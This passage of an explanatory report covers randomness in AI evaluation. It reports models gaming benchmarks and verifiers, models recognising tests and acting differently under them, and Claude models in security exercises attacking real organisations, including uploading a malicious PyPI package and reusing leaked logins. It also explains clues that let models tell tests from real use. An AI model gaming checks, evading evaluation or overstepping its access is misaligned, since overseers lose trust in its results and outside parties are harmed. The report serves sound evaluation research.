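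In April, GPU MODE had fixed a similar weakness in another contest. In *Fix Princeton cross-entropy replay exploit via phase-specific inputs*, Ammaar-Alam (2026) proposed drawing new inputs from a private list of seeds for the warm-up and each stage of timing. The list changes with every run, but the baseline and the submitted program get the same inputs, so the comparison remains fair. Ammaar-Alam explains how a program could exploit the old design but does not identify a submission that did.

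Recognising a type of input can also be legitimate. In one group of Twinkle's test matrices, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to +1 or −1. Twinkle's honest program checked for this property and used a method that took 8.4 milliseconds, where a general method would have taken over 100. That method would help anyone with such matrices, whereas the stored answers were useful only when the same input was repeated.

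There was a lot of cheating in the contests, but it isn't known how much of it depended on repeated inputs. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues counted 4,889 hacked submissions out of 141,800 (3.45%) in three contests. The rate fell to 0.37% after they added automatic checks.

### Kernels that work only in the test

In KernelBench and the GPU MODE contests, the weakness was in the test's input values. A program can also exploit the evaluator's choice of configurations, such as problem sizes. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied how often this happens when nobody asks a model to cheat.

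The study used 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's language for graphics programs. Ten were scientific calculations from *Metal-Sci* (2026), an earlier benchmark by Gallego, and twelve were cryptographic calculations from a new collection, Metal-ZK. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately. In each round, the model received the best program so far, along with that program's results on a few test configurations, and wrote a new version. The new version replaced the previous best only if it scored higher. A program scored zero if any output was wrong. Otherwise, its score reflected how close it came to the hardware's maximum speed.

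After 10 to 15 rounds, the software ran the final program on one held-out configuration, for which the model had never received results. Of the 65 runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the starting version on the test configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of these 53 programs (30%) gave wrong results or were less than 5% faster than the starting version.

#### Four types of failure

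Gallego distinguishes four ways a program can depend on the test. The table gives one example of each, with speeds relative to the starting program.

| Problem | Example | Speed in the test | Speed on the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven tuning | Claude Opus 4.7, sumcheck task | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Errors in untested code | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup-proof task | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Special code for a leaked configuration | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hash task | 10.4 | 15.7 |
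| Reliance on the data's statistics | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket task | 6.87 | 1.02 |

All the test configurations in the sumcheck task, a step in certain cryptographic proofs, used polynomials of degree 2. Claude wrote fast code for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower code for all other degrees. The held-out configuration had degree 3. The task description prohibited hard-coding configuration values, and Claude complied by having the program read the degree as it ran and then choose which code to use.

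Searching the code for suspicious conditions doesn't always reveal uneven tuning. It would have found nothing in another task, where Claude rewrote a routine that the program used three times per thread in the test. The held-out configuration used the routine fifteen times per thread, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory and reduced the speed to about a third of the starting program's.

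Gemini's program for the lookup-proof task contained a constant that was wrong by 5 units in 2^33, in code that the test configurations never ran. A correctness check on the held-out configuration is enough to catch such an error. However, it would have missed the nine cases of uneven tuning among the 16 failures, because those programs gave correct results but ran slowly. The evaluator therefore also had to measure speed.

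Three task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. For the Keccak hash function, Gemini added a fast path for exactly that configuration's values. The program passed the final test, so it counts as a success in the 30% figure. The study found four programs of this type.

The bucket task sorts numbers into groups. The test data filled the groups about evenly, while in the held-out data a few groups received many of the numbers. Gemini's program contained no special code for the test, but it used a method that was fast for even data and lost almost all its advantage on uneven data.

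#### How the study separates gaming from overfitting

Gallego classifies each failure by its mechanism. Eleven of the 16 programs treated particular configurations differently, through uneven tuning or untested code, and Gallego calls this gaming. Three used a general method that happened to suit the test data or sizes, which Gallego calls overfitting. The other two were real improvements, but they could not show a gain on the held-out configuration because the starting program already ran close to the hardware's limit there.

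Handling each known configuration separately does not count as gaming if each gets equal care. In one task, Claude wrote code for all three announced sizes and tuned them equally, and the code was still faster on the held-out size. It isn't always clear what counts as gaming, however. The routine that exhausted the processor's fast memory counts as gaming in the study, but it would also fit the description of overfitting because the program never checked which configuration it was running.

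The study shows that models can produce such programs without being told to cheat, but it doesn't establish that they intended to deceive. The selection rule rewarded speed on the test configurations and didn't penalise slowness on other configurations. But unlike the small networks that learned CoinRun, these models could read the task description, and some explained that they were writing for the benchmark.

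The 30% figure is imprecise. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task once. Even if the 53 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. Repeating three of Claude's runs gave mixed results. The sumcheck program again became slower on the held-out configuration, this time because of a different special case, but the improvement that had exhausted the fast memory did not recur.

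#### Hiding the configuration

Gallego repeated the three tasks with and without the leaked information to test whether the leak had caused the special code. All four cases of special code that depended on the leak disappeared when the description no longer revealed the held-out configuration. In one cryptographic task, the speed of GPT-5.5's program on that configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting program. The overall proportion of programs that passed did not change, so the leak mattered only in some tasks.

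Keeping a test configuration secret works only if the model can't predict it. One held-out case used a standard 256-bit hash, a size any model would have learned from public documents. A secret choice among four standard sizes has at most two bits of entropy. Two held-out grid sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed uneven tuning because they aren't powers of two, which the models had prepared for.

A larger number of random configurations would also help. Gallego proves a bound on how far a search can inflate a score. Suppose the evaluator draws N configurations independently, the possible scores span a range B, and the feedback contains k bits of information. With probability at least 1 − β, the final program's measured score exceeds its true average by no more than

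r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

For ten rounds with one bit of feedback each, N = 3 and β = 0.05, r is 1.33 times the range of scores, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models actually received. These are worst-case figures, and a typical search will inflate its score much less. But because some inflation is possible, one more test on an unused configuration can be more informative than a high score on three familiar ones.

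Other researchers have seen similar specialisation in code. Shetty and Jain (2025) report models overfitting to the tests in GSO, a collection of code-optimisation tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) has a separate category for agents that tailor their work to checks they can see or infer, for example by branching on a file name or case identifier.

### Puzzles with unlimited instances

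Developers also train language models on generated puzzles, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. Reasoning Gym, a software library released in 2025, contains more than 100 puzzle generators with matching checkers. The user chooses a type of puzzle, a difficulty and a seed, and can generate as many new instances as training requires, so the model has no finite set of answers to memorise. As in Procgen, however, the model can still exploit something that every instance has in common.

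Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found such a shortcut in SLR-Bench, an automatically generated set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and the direction each one travels, and the model has to find a general rule that explains the directions. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east.

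An answer that just lists train0 as eastbound also passes if the checker only tests whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction. The model doesn't need to predict anything, because the puzzle contains all the information the checker will use. A new seed would produce different trains, but their directions would still be in the question.

The researchers detect this shortcut with isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks the same answer twice. The second check uses a logically equivalent puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train0 no longer applies to anything. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones.

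The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, all trained with verifiable rewards, regularly took the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Some answers listed the trains openly, while others disguised the list as a rule about individually named cars. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

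These comparisons can't show that the training method was responsible, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly gave answers that failed when the names changed, while the gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the renaming checker.

Renaming the trains removes one clue, but an answer can still pass without giving a general rule. For example, a long answer could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, which renaming doesn't change. Testing the answer on additional trains would expose this shortcut. The study also covers only one type of puzzle, so it doesn't show how common such shortcuts are in Reasoning Gym or other training sets.

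### Fixed seeds as a defence

Fixed seeds caused the problem in MLE-bench, but Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, *Reward hacking prevention*, recommends them. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. To stop programs from exploiting the scoring function, the guide recommends "deterministic evaluation with fixed random seeds", followed by a test of the winning programs on held-out data.

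A fixed seed prevents the search from selecting a program just because its test inputs were easier. Suppose 100 programs are equally good, but random differences between tests give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 25 points too high, and the search will select that program even though it is no better than the others. With a fixed seed, all programs face the same inputs, and resubmitting a program gives the same score unless the program itself is random. This would have stopped the agent in the *EdgeBench* NetHack task from benefiting from repeated attempts.

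The same guide suggests running each program twice on one input to catch programs that guess their outputs at random. That test would not have caught Twinkle's stored answers, because they were identical and correct every time.

Held-out data protects against the opposite risk, that the search finds a program that works only on the fixed inputs. Selecting the best of many programs favours those that happen to suit these inputs, even if none contains code written specifically for them. A final test on new inputs shows whether a program has this problem, as it did for the robot controller in *EdgeBench*. The evaluator has to keep the held-out data, and the scores on it, out of the search.

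Held-out tests can miss shortcuts. In *EvilGenie*, a study of programming agents, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found several programs that passed the held-out tests with rules of thumb instead of a full solution. On clearly worded problems, no program that openly cheated passed all the tests.

An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both approaches by using the same secret seeds for all programs in one round and new seeds in the next. Ammaar-Alam's repair similarly gives the baseline and the submission the same private inputs in each run. The main drawback is extra computation, because scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, so the evaluator has to rerun the current best program on each new set of inputs.

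## Can a model recognise a test from the way it was generated?

Language models can often tell a test from real use. They can recognise some tests by regularities in the way developers generate them, and some by their content, such as an obvious temptation to misbehave. No published study appears to have measured how much each of these clues contributes to recognition.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Such a model can behave better during the test than it would elsewhere, much as Ofria's digital organisms stopped reproducing whenever they recognised the test environment. It doesn't have to know any input or answer in advance, whereas the programs that cheated on KernelBench or MLE-bench did.

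### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise an evaluation is to show it the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning real use. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models classify such transcripts well above chance. But the question itself alerts the model to the possibility of a test, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have noticed one while working on the original task.

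Researchers can instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, usually by having a second language model search it for remarks about being tested. Some models have made such remarks openly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening", as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

Counting these remarks can give a misleading trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models identified evaluations when asked after an interaction rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, but the rate at which they mentioned an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness had dropped by about four fifths.

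Models also mistake real use for a test. Donnelly and colleagues found mentions of an intention to evaluate the model in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 14.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 9.5% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Some WildChat users were trying out ways to get round a chatbot's safety rules, so a few of the mentions on WildChat prompts may have been correct.

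A third method examines the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these activations to score how strongly the model represents being in a test. Probes can easily learn the wrong distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a study by Devbunova in which probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chat messages mainly detected the format of the prompt. When format no longer predicted context in the training examples, the probes did find a signal for context.

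#### A model that marks its own suspicions

To check whether a probe detects silent recognition, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model that signals this in its answers. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluations from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers.

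Without any hint about its situation, the model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, but to none of its answers on HarmBench. When the researchers told the model that it was one of the fictional models and was being evaluated, it added the sign to 94.3% of its HarmBench answers. The model seems to associate the sign with evaluation, but without a hint it mostly recognised questions that looked like an exam.

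The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes, 22 scores from a method that translates activations into words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently beat chance. All of these methods were built on the original Qwen model, and the extra training may have changed how the new model represents evaluations. They might therefore do better on an ordinary model. For now, a negative probe result is poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

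### Figures for the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, has figures from two very different settings. In the first, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation in each task and had Astra produce the final turn, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

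The rate in the original conversations was only 0.76%, but several models had produced those, so the comparison doesn't show how often Astra would suspect a test in real work. OpenAI considers it more informative to show GPT-5.6 Sol the original run and Astra's simulated one and ask which is real. Sol picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Astra is more capable than Sol and might have done better as the judge.

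In the second setting, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, looked for deception and sabotage in six environments. Astra mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning far more often here, in 41.1% of runs at the "xhigh" reasoning level and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at xhigh. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the test and Apollo had only three days for testing.

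GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026 and showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's overview as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the increase in visible signs may partly reflect a change in what the model writes down. The Claude figures show that remarks about being tested and recognition of tests can even move in opposite directions.

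Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which altering activations related to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another study they cite, adding or removing remarks about an evaluation had at most small effects on the answers of open models. OpenAI tried to separate awareness from behaviour by leaving out every Codex task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Remarks about testing therefore can't explain the improvement, though it could still be due to models recognising tests without saying so.

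### Clues in the task and clues in its surroundings

AISI argues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some evaluation awareness comes from the task itself and may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows roughly how people use it could reasonably suspect a test from the assignment alone, even if the details were convincing.

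To find out whether the task or the testing software reveals a test, AISI collected real coding tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ran these and its sabotage scenarios through the same two versions of its testing software. If a model flags a real task as a possible test only when the task runs in the testing software, the clue must be in the software. If it flags a sabotage scenario but not a real task in the same software, the clue is in the scenario.

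In one set of OpenAI's tests, the task itself contained clues that it was a test. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and placed a vulnerable server nearby that they had no permission to attack. When Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it, much of its reasoning was about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how OpenAI had built the trap. Changing the server names or the seed would not have removed either clue.

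#### Making the same tests more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on generated scenarios. The study used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates everyone and everything in it, including the software that the tested model tries to use. The auditor is given a kind of misbehaviour to look for, and the audit runs for up to 30 turns.

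Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the audit. A model that couldn't tell the difference would average 50%. A direct comparison is easier than spotting a test unprompted, so the researchers treat the result as close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, and remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning as a lower limit.

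They then tried two improvements. In the first, the auditor drafts its next action and a copy of the tested model explains what makes it look artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy chooses whichever version looks more like real use. Four drafts go through two rounds of this in parallel, then compete in a knockout, and the auditor uses the winner. The second improvement, for coding tests, puts the tested model inside a real agent program such as Claude Code, so that its standing instructions and tool descriptions match those in actual use.

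| Model tested | Ordinary audit | Audit with revised actions | Ordinary coding audit | Coding audit in a real agent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both changes raised the win rate, so some of the recognition must have come from how the tests were put together. But even the best result was only about half the rate an indistinguishable test would achieve. For three of the four models, realistic agent software alone brought the rate no higher than 3%, so those audits were recognisable mostly for other reasons.

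Revising the auditor's actions also changed the content of the tests. The audits became longer, more gradual and less blatant, and followed their original instructions less closely. The gains persisted among audits that stayed close to their instructions, so a change of subject matter can't fully explain them. Still, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a more natural style from that of a less obvious temptation.

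The tested models behaved differently in the more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but went along with similar harm when the auditor placed it inside routine work. GPT-5.5 became less likely to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic audits no longer combined clear wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore it, and nobody to turn to. Removing a clue that a scenario is a test may therefore also remove the situation the test was meant to create.

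The researchers also used a similar amount of computing power on more attempts with the ordinary auditor, allowing 235 turns across several branches. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for revised actions on the same set of instructions. Changing how the auditor wrote scenarios therefore worked better than picking the best of many written in the usual way, though the branches were several times longer than ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognise as tests.

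OpenAI's Codex simulation came much closer to 50%. It started from real tasks and conversations, and a language model invented only the tool responses in the last turn. The two studies used different judges and material, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that invented tasks are harder to disguise than simulated tools.

### Why scenarios written by language models repeat themselves

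When a language model writes a scenario, it has to choose names, places, amounts and events. Its choices are often heavily skewed towards a few options, as in Gu and colleagues' security-patrol test. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) measured this skew. In July 2026, Bruckner sent short requests to 165 models through a commercial service, asking for a random number, letter, word, colour, animal or city, a coin flip, or a favourite number or colour. There were ten tasks in each of four languages. Bruckner repeated each request 30 times for most models and 15 times for expensive ones, collecting 326,047 responses for $34.44.

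The median entropy of the answers to a request was 1.00 bit, the same as one flip of a fair coin. A uniform random choice from 1 to 100 would have 6.64 bits. The most common answer typically accounted for 71% of a model's responses. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47 and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53.

These preferences differ enough between models to help identify them. Bruckner compared sets of answers using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two halves of the same model's answers to a request had a median distance of 0.075, compared with 0.489 for answers from different models. Bruckner then used all 40 requests to check whether a service was running the model it advertised. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the check accepted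 7.3% of false claims and rejected 7.3% of true ones. With about 120 answers to eight of the requests, the error rate was 10.6%. Identifying a model's family without a claim to check was harder and succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Bruckner attributes the preferences to several aspects of how a model is built, including how it divides text into tokens, how often words appear in its training data, and later training on what people prefer. A better source of random numbers would not remove them, because if a model gives one name a probability of 71%, even a perfect random draw will return that name 71% of the time.

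Requesting items separately seems to make the problem worse. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which numbers from independent requests failed statistical tests more often than numbers generated together in one response. In a single response, the earlier choices are part of the model's input, so it can vary the next one. Separate requests don't include those choices, so a developer who uses a thousand of them to generate a thousand scenarios may get the same few characters and plots many times.

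#### From random numbers to test scenarios

Bruckner did not test evaluation scenarios, so the idea that the same skew helps models recognise them is an inference. Other evidence makes it plausible. In a study that Bruckner cites, Sun and colleagues identified with 97% accuracy which of five models had written a full chat response, so a model's habits also show in longer texts. Anthropic says that messages from supposed humans can reveal a simulation if they read as though a language model wrote them.

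Several steps in the argument still lack evidence. Bruckner's method compares many answers to the same request, while a model in a test usually sees one scenario. Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers specifically to identify authors, and a model being tested may not have that ability. Text written by a language model is also not necessarily part of a test, because agents in real use read messages, code and documents written by other models.

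A model can recognise tests written by another model without sharing that model's habits. Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor in almost all of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, yet GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 distinguished its ordinary audits from real conversations more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did. Using different models to write and take the tests is therefore not enough to hide where the tests came from.

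### Real systems mistaken for simulations

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

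In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, the model kept returning to the view that the environment was simulated, even when it saw signs that it was real. For example, it described scanners that examined its package as a realistic part of the simulation.

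Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident without its context, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs that the system was real led it to say the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Adding one line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

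In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents to Claude's apparent belief that its targets were part of the simulation. After these experiments, it withdrew that explanation as too confident. It now thinks the prompt's false statement was only part of the cause, because the model's reasoning was also biased towards conclusions that let it continue its task. The models in the other incidents made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica, then stopped its attack when it discovered that the internet was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack.

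These cases show a weakness in measuring evaluation awareness only on tests. A model that called every environment a simulation would be right on every test, even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. To measure that ability, an evaluator also needs to know how often a model, preferably the same one, mistakes real tasks for tests.

They also make it harder to interpret bad behaviour in a test. When Anthropic recreated the exercise as an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. AISI had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 simulated exercises and often considered that they might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result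 is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real system. After the Claude incidents, however, an evaluator can't assume that a model is right when it says its targets are fake.

### Why a strong generator can't hide the difference

Suppose a model sees tests and real tasks equally often and has to say which is which. Let P be the probability distribution of the tests and Q that of the real tasks. The best possible accuracy is

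½ + ½ D(P, Q),

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If the distributions are identical, D is 0 and the model can only guess. If they have nothing in common, D is 1 and perfect accuracy is possible.

For example, a test generator might choose a company name from a list of ten that together appear in only 1% of real tasks. A model that answers "test" whenever it sees one of these names classifies every test and 99% of real tasks correctly. D is at least 0.99, and the accuracy is 99.5%. Choosing among the ten names with a cryptographically strong random number generator would not change the accuracy, because it would not change which names are on the list. For the same reason, a strong random number generator would not have moved CoinRun's coin from the right-hand end.

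Several weak clues can together be strong evidence that a task is a test. If a feature is twice as common in tests as in real tasks, detecting it doubles the odds that the task is a test. Detecting ten such features, if they are independent, multiplies the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. Even if only one task in a thousand were a test, detecting all ten would raise the probability of a test to about one half. Removing only the most obvious regularity may therefore make less difference than an evaluator expects.

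To make tests harder to recognise, the evaluator has to bring their distribution closer to that of real use, for instance by starting from real tasks, as OpenAI did. This is hardest for dangerous situations that almost never occur in real use, because any test of them will be unusual. Where suitable real work exists, the evaluator can avoid the difference by inspecting some of that work instead. A strong generator is useful for choosing which pieces to inspect.

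## When must evaluation randomness be cryptographically strong?

An evaluator needs a cryptographically strong generator if a model could gain by predicting the random numbers and has enough information and computing power to do so. This is usually true of hidden test inputs and of the choice of which outputs to inspect, but it isn't true of the random numbers that set a neural network's starting weights. Even a strong generator gives no protection if the model can read the seed or has already seen the items.

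### The next-bit test

In 1982, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali made the idea of an unpredictable generator precise. Their definition concerns a generator that stretches a secret seed of n random bits into a longer sequence b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. A predictor A sees the first i bits and guesses the next one. The generator passes the next-bit test if, for every feasible predictor and every position i,

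Pr[A(b₁, …, bᵢ) = bᵢ₊₁] ≤ ½ + ν(n),

where ν(n) is negligible. This means that as the seed gets longer, ν(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every higher power, as 2⁻ⁿ does. A predictor is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Random guessing succeeds half the time, so ν(n) is the most a predictor can gain over guessing. The toy generator fails badly because its lowest bit alternates.

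Andrew Yao proved, also in 1982, that a generator passes the next-bit test exactly when no feasible test can distinguish its output from truly random bits. Passing therefore rules out any defect that a feasible test could detect, including one that shows up only when someone compares widely separated numbers.

Half of the proof is easy, because a successful predictor is itself such a test. It guesses right more often on the generator's output than on truly random bits. For the other half, suppose some test flags 1,000-bit sequences from the generator 60% of the time and truly random ones 50% of the time. If we replace the bits of a random sequence with the generator's, one by one from the left, the flagging rate rises from 50% to 60% over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must raise it by 0.01 percentage points or more.

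A predictor can exploit that position. It takes the generator's bits up to that point, guesses the next bit, fills in the rest at random and runs the test. It keeps its guess if the test flags the sequence and reverses the guess if not. It will be right at least 50.01% of the time.

Yao's theorem implies that a model can't do noticeably better on items made with a strong generator and a secret seed than on items made with truly random numbers, whatever strategy it uses. If it could, the evaluator could use its score to tell the two apart, which no feasible test can do. This guarantee doesn't cover regularities in how the items are built, such as the position of CoinRun's coin, which would appear with truly random numbers too.

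The existence of cryptographically strong generators is an unproved assumption. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. When Quanta Magazine discussed the question in 2022, nobody had proved that any function in use was one-way. Cryptographers rely on functions that have survived years of attempts to break them.

### How much entropy a seed needs

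The formal definition describes what happens as seeds grow, so an evaluator can't use it to judge whether a particular seed is long enough. For that, cryptographers specify how much time and data an attacker has. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) gives an example for a method of authenticating messages with the cipher AES. An attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks is believed to have at most a 2^−20 chance of breaking the method, or about one in a million.

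AI models differ widely in how much computation they can use to search for a seed. An agent that can run code can do such a search, as one did in the bandit test, but the networks that played CoinRun couldn't. The evaluator should also count any preparation before the test, such as building the table that let a bot look up NetHack's 32-bit seeds.

The simplest attack is exhaustive search, in which an attacker tries seeds until one reproduces the numbers already seen. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible seed at two speeds. On average, a search would succeed halfway through.

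| Seed | Possible values | Entropy in bits | At a million seeds a second | At a trillion seeds a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in public code | 1 | 0 | no search needed | no search needed |
| Clock in seconds, day known | 86,400 | 16.4 | 0.09 seconds | under a microsecond |
| Random 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 | 72 minutes | 4 milliseconds |
| Random 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 | 585,000 years | 7 months |
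| Random 128-bit number | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 | 10^25 years | 10^19 years |
| 256 bits from the operating system | 1.2 × 10^77 | 256 | 4 × 10^63 years | 4 × 10^57 years |

An agent with an ordinary computer could find any of the first three seeds during a test. A 64-bit seed would stop that agent but perhaps not someone with a large cluster. In a conference talk on quantum attacks, Jaques (2024) rated a 56-bit search as far too easy, a 64-bit search as probably too easy and a 128-bit search as apparently safe. A quantum computer could in theory search 2^n possibilities in about 2^(n/2) steps, so a 128-bit search would take about 2^64 steps and a 256-bit search about 2^128.

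Operating systems gather entropy from unpredictable physical events, so a program can easily get 256 bits of it. The figures in the table assume that every value is equally likely. People tend to pick popular seeds such as 42, so a seed they choose has far less entropy than its length suggests, even if they keep it secret.

A long seed doesn't make a weak algorithm secure. Even if an evaluator seeded the Mersenne Twister with 256 secret bits, an observer could still calculate its internal state from its outputs.

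### Four questions for an evaluator

Strong generators and secret seeds aren't necessary everywhere. An evaluator can decide by asking four questions about each use of random numbers:

1. Could a model, or anyone responsible for it, gain by predicting the numbers?
2. Can the model see the generator's outputs, or the code and settings behind them?
3. Can the model run long calculations, or carry information from one attempt to the next?
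4. Will the evaluator use the same draws again?

If nobody could gain by predicting the random draws, any well-tested PRNG with a recorded seed is good enough. If prediction would bring a gain, and the model has both information to predict from and the ability to use it, the evaluator needs a cryptographically strong generator and a secret seed with at least 128 bits of entropy. If the same draws would otherwise be reused, the evaluator also needs fresh seeds, because a model can memorise repeated draws even from a strong generator.

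The second question is the easiest to get wrong. MLE-bench protected the stored answers but left the seed in scripts that agents could read. Agents can also learn something about hidden inputs from a score. Tests usually need so few random numbers that a strong generator adds very little computation, so an evaluator who is unsure how to answer these questions should use one.

#### Starting weights and training levels

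Before training, software fills a neural network with small random weights. Predicting these weights gives the untrained network no advantage, and they don't determine what the test will contain. An ordinary PRNG with a recorded seed is the better choice because other researchers can then repeat the training run. A researcher could still try many seeds and report only the best result. A strong generator would not prevent this; the researcher would have to announce the seeds in advance or report the results for all of them.

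Whether training levels need cryptographically strong randomness depends on what the agent can do. The agents in the Procgen experiments needed more levels, and a stronger generator would not have helped them. An agent that can run code during training, or remember earlier episodes, could in principle look for the generator's state and receive a reward for using it.

Developers can limit this without making training much slower by drawing each level's seed from a cryptographically strong generator and using a fast, ordinary one for the details. If an agent works out the fast generator's state, it can predict only the rest of that level.

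#### Hidden inputs and inspections

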